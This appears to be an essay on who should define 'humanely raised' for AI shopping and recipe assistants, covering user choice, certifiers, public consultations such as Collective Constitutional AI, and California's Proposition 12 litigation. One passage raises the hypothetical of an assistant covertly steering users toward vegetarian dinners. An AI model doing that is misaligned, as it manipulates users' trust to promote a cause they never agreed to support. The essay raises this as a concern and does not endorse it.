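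Another reply is that arrests may be a biased measure of behaviour. COMPAS's critics and defenders both counted arrests, and police may arrest people in one neighbourhood for things they overlook in another, so the measured base rates could differ more than people's behaviour does. This is a problem of construct validity. Better data might narrow the gap, but the formula would still apply to any remaining difference.

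A court could also respond to a high score with help for housing or addiction instead of jail. A false positive would then do much less harm, and unequal false positive rates would matter less.

The same arithmetic applies to an app that predicts which egg farms mistreat their hens. Suppose half of the large farms and a fifth of the small ones do, with PPV and FNR as before. The app then wrongly rejects 20% of the good large farms and 5% of the good small ones, which a careful farmer with a large flock could fairly resent. The developer could lower the rate for large farms to 5% while keeping the app's rejections equally reliable, but the app would then catch only 100 of every 500 large farms that mistreat their hens, instead of 400.

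## Who should set the definition

A developer who avoids wrongly rejecting good large farms, and so misses most of the bad ones, has decided how to weigh fairness to farmers against the welfare of hens. She probably decided this alone, but users, producers, certifiers, scientists and voters all have some claim to make that decision.

### The developer or the user

Hardly anyone choosing a pizza wants to work out whether cheese made with calf rennet is vegetarian, but a developer can spend a month studying the question and settle it for everybody. With a shared definition, farmers can also find out what they would have to change to qualify, which they couldn't do if every shopper used her own.

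Klenk objects that such presets are opaque, so users have to take them on trust. A user sees the list of restaurants but not the moral judgement behind it. People also trust experts, but they can usually discover a mistake, as when a patient notices that the pills don't work. A vegetarian whose app ignores bone char can't detect the mistake by taste. Publishing the definition helps a little, since campaigners can read it even if most users don't.

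Giubilini and Savulescu would let the user choose the principles. They argue that their software advisor respects her autonomy, because she can always reject its advice, and even increases it, by helping her act on principles she tends to forget in the supermarket. Klenk objects that this version only satisfies her preferences more consistently. A man who thinks hens don't matter would always get the cheapest eggs. If he used to buy free-range eggs now and then because he felt sorry for the birds, the app might lead him to stop.

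Giubilini and Savulescu offer a partial answer: the advisor could also help people revise their principles by pointing out where these clash with their judgements about particular cases. This would help someone who cares about ducks but is callous about hens, but not someone who is callous about both.

O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, doubt that a user could tell whether the software follows her values. Other people decide which options it can show and in what order, and their choices influence her in ways she can't reconstruct. The company may also have something to sell. A detailed record of her values would interest her employer, her landlord and the security services.

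Bennaceur, Hassett and colleagues (2023), in *Values@Runtime*, built a prototype shopping app that gives users unusual control. Users can decide whether "local" food means food from their region or from their country. They can score the importance of attributes such as "organic" on a ten-point scale, set limits such as 1,500 miles of travel, and make some attributes strict requirements. The app compares what they buy with what they said they valued and suggests substitutes that fit those values better. Users who keep ignoring the suggestions can change their definitions instead of their shopping, which seems right, since people often learn what they care about by having to choose.

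Even so, the designers chose the three values on offer: culture, sustainability and social good. They picked attributes for which product data already existed, and they put "vegetarian" under culture, next to kosher and halal. The app checks whether a product is vegetarian by looking for forbidden ingredients. A woman who avoids meat for the sake of animals can use this setting to say what she doesn't eat, but not why, and it would not stop the app from recommending eggs from caged hens. This is the kind of outside influence that worries O'Neill and colleagues, though nobody intended any harm.

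Users may also stop thinking about the question. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, compare telling someone that it is raining with pointing at the window so that she can see for herself. An app that only tells a shopper which eggs to buy leaves her dependent on it. If it showed her how the hens live and asked what she objects to, she would have her own reasons, and would keep them if the app shut down. Landes and colleagues therefore favour advisors that question the user. Few people want to be questioned every time they buy eggs, but they might tolerate it once, when they set up the app.

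### When the user has said nothing

Most people who ask an assistant for a quick dinner idea don't mention animals, but the assistant still has to suggest a dish with or without meat.

The assistant could suggest whatever most people like. The user asked for dinner, not moral guidance, and an assistant that steered her towards vegetarian food without telling her would be using her trust to promote a cause she hadn't agreed to support. A company that did this for animals could later do it for a religion or a political party. Many users would also resent it if they found out, and switch to an assistant that didn't do this.

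But suggesting the popular dish also has moral consequences, mostly for animals. The user loses little from a meatless suggestion, because she can ask for chicken in a few words. Defaults can also strongly affect what people choose. Pelle Guldborg Hansen and colleagues (2019), in *Nudging healthy and sustainable food choices*, changed the default lunch at three Danish conferences. At most 13% of guests took the vegetarian meal when they had to ask for it, but more than 85% did when they had to ask for meat instead.

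Both sides can use this result, because it suggests that a default could change a huge number of meals and also that people go along with choices they never really made. A recipe is easier to ignore than a lunch already on the table, so an assistant's suggestion would probably have a smaller effect.

For recipes, the assistant can avoid most of the problem by suggesting three dishes, at least one of them meatless. An agent that buys eggs every week can't do that, because it has to put one carton in the basket. It should ask the user at the start, since one answer would cover 52 purchases a year. If it can't ask, it should tell the user which default it used and how to change it. Otherwise it may act like most of the travel-booking agents, which chose the bullfight when their customers never mentioned animals.

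### Producers and certifiers

Farmers know things about hens that most programmers don't, such as what happens to a flock when a fox gets in. A certifier can revise its standard in months, while a legislature may take a decade. If there are several certifiers, a shopper can pick a strict one.

A company that sets its own definition can choose one it already meets, such as the feed-only definition of "humanely raised" in FSIS's guideline. Most consumers in AWI's 2021 survey opposed letting producers set the definition. An independent certifier is better, but the farms it certifies pay its fees and can switch to a more lenient one.

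But excluding producers entirely would be a mistake, because a standard written without them might require something that kills hens or that only one farm in the country can afford. Producers can provide good information about what a rule would do, though they are much worse at judging how strict it should be.

### Scientists, and the people they measure

Scientists can find out how much room a hen needs to turn round, but they have no special authority to decide whether the hen is owed that room. The European and Australian verdicts on sow stalls were opposite, but both were mixed claims because each depended on a value judgement about welfare.

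Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian (2022) argue in *Democratising Measurement* that, at least when a measure will guide public policy, everyone with a stake in the research should help to make the value judgement behind it. Their example is human well-being. If a scientist makes the judgement herself, she makes it for people who never agreed to it. She could instead treat "well-being" as a technical term that means only what her questionnaire measures, but ministers and journalists would still read the word in its ordinary sense.

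Researchers worked with Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship, which wanted to know whether its work helped people to thrive. The researchers, the charity's staff and people who had lived through hardship decided together what "thriving" should mean. Their definition was meant only for that charity's work. This makes agreement easier, because nobody has to decide what thriving means for wealthy people.

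The method is slow, a small group can't speak for everyone in hardship, and whoever runs the meetings has a lot of influence over the result. But a charity that invented its own measure might have counted how many people found a job and never learned that some cared more about not having to beg for help.

### Asking a thousand people

Language models have millions of users, too many to meet in person, so Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, consulted the public online. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

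About 1,000 American adults, chosen to be roughly representative, wrote rules for an AI system and voted on one another's suggestions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The software, Polis, grouped people by how they voted, so the researchers could look for statements with support in every group. They merged duplicates, rewrote the statements as principles, and trained a model on them. For comparison, they trained another model on principles that Anthropic's staff had written.

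About half the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The two models did about equally well in language, maths, and helpfulness and harmlessness. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions the researchers tested. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question positively where the other model refused.

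These differences are small for such a large consultation, and they come from one model of each kind. A bigger problem is that a rule every group supports will rarely settle a dispute. The participants disagreed over whether AI should put the common good before individual liberty, so the final principles favour neither. Every group would probably support "animals should not suffer needlessly", but not all of them would support "killing a healthy hen is inhumane". The public could supply the value for an app that has to classify a particular farm, but the app would still need a definition.

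Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2019) got closer to a working rule in *WeBuildAI*. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh organisation that sends surplus food to places such as food pantries. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each chose repeatedly between two possible recipients that differed in factors such as distance, local poverty and time since the last donation. Most of them trained a model of their own judgement this way. For each new donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients and gives them points by rank. The points are then added up, a method called a *Borda count*, and the recipient with the most points ranks first.

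When the researchers tested the system on past donations, it sent more food to poorer areas than the staff had, without making volunteers drive much further. Nobody had to define "fair" in words, which probably helped. But somebody still had to choose which facts the participants would see and how much each group's votes would count, and the staff's counted most.

In a later consultation, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank answers to contested questions, and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. The rankings mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI made the final decision, changing some of the rules and declining to change others.

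### California votes on a cage

California's voters have twice set binding definitions of cruelty to hens. In 2008 they passed Proposition 2, which required farmers to give hens, breeding pigs and calves enough room to lie down, stand up, turn round and stretch their limbs. The requirement was close to the Brambell Committee's proposal from the 1960s, and it gave no dimensions. An egg farmer sued, arguing that he couldn't tell how big his cages had to be. In 2015 the federal appeal court in *Cramer v. Harris* disagreed, because anyone can measure a hen's wingspan and turning circle.

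That is true of one hen, but it does not determine how much room a farmer must provide if only some of the hens stretch at once. Proposition 12, which voters passed in 2018, added minimums of 24 square feet (2.2 m²) for a breeding pig and 43 square feet (4 m²) for a calf. The next table gives the figures for hens. The first comes from KJZZ's *Arizona judge rules against cage-free requirements for egg producers* (2026), and the food-safety rule was the state government's.

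| Housing or rule | Floor space per hen |
|---|---|
| Smallest conventional cages | 67 sq in (about 430 cm²) |
| California food-safety rule, larger cages, from 2015 | 116 sq in (about 750 cm²) |
| Proposition 12, from 2020 | 144 sq in (about 930 cm²) |
| Proposition 12, from 2022 | no cages, and 144 to 216 sq in (about 930 to 1,390 cm²), depending on the building |

The last row comes from United Egg Producers, an industry association whose guidelines Proposition 12 refers to for cage-free hens. More than 7.5 million people, or 63%, voted for the measure, according to *In win for animals, the Save Our Bacon Act is excluded* by Humane World for Animals, which supports the measure. Few of those voters are likely to have read the guidelines. Egg producers therefore decided how much floor space a cage-free hen should have, although it was the public who decided that cages were cruel.

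Some animal advocates, including the Humane Farming Association and PETA, opposed Proposition 12 because they thought it far too weak. They objected to calling eggs "cage-free" or humane when the hens had about a square foot each. They shared the supporters' concern for hens but disagreed about what that concern required.

Voters and legislators have an authority that app developers lack, because their decisions bind even people who don't care about hens. A label helps only the hens whose eggs a concerned shopper buys. In 2018 most American eggs came from caged hens, so many of the Californians who voted against cages that year had presumably been buying them. They may have been hypocrites, or willing to pay more only if everyone else did too. An app could infer from their shopping that they didn't mind cages, or from their votes that they did.

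Progressive Grocer's *Trump Administration Blames California for High Egg Prices* quotes Brooke Rollins, the US agriculture secretary, objecting that Californians have to buy more expensive eggs whether or not they want to, and that California's rules affect other states. The rules apply to everything sold in California, wherever the animal lived, and almost all of the state's pork comes from elsewhere. A pig farmer in Iowa may therefore have to follow Proposition 12 to sell there, even though he had no vote on it.

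Pork producers took this second objection to the Supreme Court and lost five to four in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). They had argued that the costs to farmers outweighed the benefits to Californians. Justice Gorsuch, in a part of his opinion that two other justices joined, answered that a judge has no way to weigh money against a moral concern for animals, and that such choices usually belong to voters and their representatives. That is a sensible view of what judges can do. Voters have more right to make the choice, but they too have to guess, because they have no better way to compare the two.

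### The egg lawsuits

In July 2025 the federal government sued California over its egg rules, which it blamed for high prices. It relied on the Egg Products Inspection Act of 1970, which stops states from adding their own standards for the "quality" or "condition" of eggs. The case therefore depends partly on whether those words cover how a hen is housed. The government argues that they do, which is odd, because an egg from a caged hen can be identical to any other egg in every respect that an inspector could check.

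No court has yet answered that question in these suits. In March 2026 Judge Mark Scarsi dismissed the case for lack of *standing*, because the government had not shown any injury of its own. He explains in the US District Court for the Central District of California's *Order re* (2026) that neither higher prices for shoppers nor the mere existence of a state law that conflicts with a federal one counts as an injury to the government. He let the government try again, and it filed a new complaint on 1 April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. The State of California*.

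On 2 October he refused to dismiss the new version, so the case against California continues. But he also let California appeal immediately, because judges could reasonably disagree about the government's standing, according to Atkins (2026) in *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*. Five days later Judge Jane Beckering dismissed a similar federal suit against Michigan's cage-free law, again for lack of standing (CBS News, *Judge tosses Trump administration's lawsuit over Michigan's cage-free egg production*). *Trump Admin Challenge To Mich. Egg Rules Tossed For Now* (Konnath, 2026) reports that she also let the government amend its complaint.

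Some egg farmers now defend these laws. The Association of California Egg Farmers joined the case on California's side. In Michigan Public's *Federal lawsuit against Michigan's cage-free egg law thrown out by judge* (2026), the head of the state's poultry association says its farmers spent "millions and millions of dollars" rebuilding their barns. If the law were struck down, they would have to compete with farmers who had spent nothing. A definition can gain supporters simply because people have paid to comply with it.

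Arizona's Department of Agriculture imposed the state's cage-free rule after a bill to ban cages failed in the legislature. During the debate on the bill, a lobbyist for the Arizona Farm Bureau told legislators that hens showed much the same signs of stress with or without cages. John Kavanagh, a Republican senator, called it cruel to keep a hen from spreading her wings. The lobbyist was using a feelings account of welfare, while Kavanagh relied partly on natural living, so better stress measurements might not have changed his mind.

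In November 2026 Judge Scott Blaney struck down the rule because Arizona's agencies may make only rules that the legislature has specifically authorised. The ruling was about who had the power to decide, so the rule's cost made no difference. The department had estimated that cost at up to 39 cents a dozen, or less than $8.80 a year for the average person, which most people would consider a small price for ending cages.

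Congress could overrule the states on meat. The House of Representatives has passed a farm bill that would stop states from imposing some of their animal-housing standards on products from elsewhere, but the Senate committee's version omits that provision. The two chambers had not resolved the difference by late November, according to IBTimes UK's *'I Could Lose My Market'* (2026). Joe Maxwell, a Missouri pig farmer, opposes the House provision because his hogs fetch about 5% more in California.

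### The hens have no vote

None of these procedures includes the animals, who have more at stake than anyone. Shoppers can complain about the price of eggs and farmers can hire lawyers, but animals need people to speak for them. The animal groups in the California case joined it as organisations that had helped to pass the laws. They may know what is good for hens, but hens cannot choose or dismiss them.

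Researchers can measure some of what hens want by making them work for it. Jonathan Cooper and Michael Appleby (2003) found that hens about to lay would work at least as hard to get through a door to a nest box as they would to reach food after four hours without any. This is better evidence about nest boxes than any survey of shoppers. A team that defines "humanely raised" could use such results as the closest substitute for the hens' own opinions.

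In a preference test, a hen can choose only between the options a researcher gives her, and her choice reflects what she wants for the next few minutes. She may prefer a field that will give her a gut disease. She also can't tell us whether 18 months of good life would make up for an early death. People have to answer that for her, and most of them have a stake in the answer because they eat eggs.

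### Fair procedures instead of the right answer

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that developers should look for principles that people with different moral views could accept as fair, rather than for the one true morality. His reasons are that people will go on disagreeing about morality, and that imposing one view on everyone would be wrong even if its supporters were sure of it. He discusses three ways of finding such principles: looking for values that different moral traditions already share, asking what people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society, and combining people's views by voting or discussion.

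This is attractive to anyone who has to define "humane", because people who lose the argument over a definition could still accept it, as people accept a government they voted against. It would also answer part of Klenk's complaint about presets, since the user would at least know where the definition came from.

But shared values will mostly rule out practices that hardly anyone defends, such as torturing hens for fun. Voting can settle more questions, although the result may depend on how the vote is organised. Suppose three equal groups of voters rank three definitions of "humanely raised": health (few deaths and injuries), comfort (few hours of pain) and pasture (daily life on grass).

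| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | health | comfort | pasture |
| Group 2 | comfort | pasture | health |
| Group 3 | pasture | health | comfort |

Two groups out of three prefer health to comfort, two prefer comfort to pasture, and two prefer pasture to health. Whichever definition wins, a majority prefers another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. If the voters compare two definitions and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome. A Borda count gives a three-way tie. The problem doesn't arise in every vote, but people who value different parts of a hen's life could easily produce it.

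The philosopher John Rawls proposed choosing rules without knowing one's own position, behind what he called a *veil of ignorance*. People who don't know whether they will be rich or poor have a reason to choose rules that are bearable for both. Rawls did not extend this to animals, but Mark Rowlands has argued that the veil should also hide which species one belongs to. The United States has nearly as many laying hens as people. Someone with a good chance of being a hen would be very unlikely to accept a cage to save 39 cents on a dozen eggs, and might not agree to slaughter either.

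If the veil of ignorance hides only people's positions in human society, cheap eggs look much more attractive. A developer who wants a fair procedure must therefore first decide whether hens count as parties to it. People disagree about that for the same reasons they disagree about "humane", and she can't settle it by holding a vote, because she would need to know whose interests the voters should represent.
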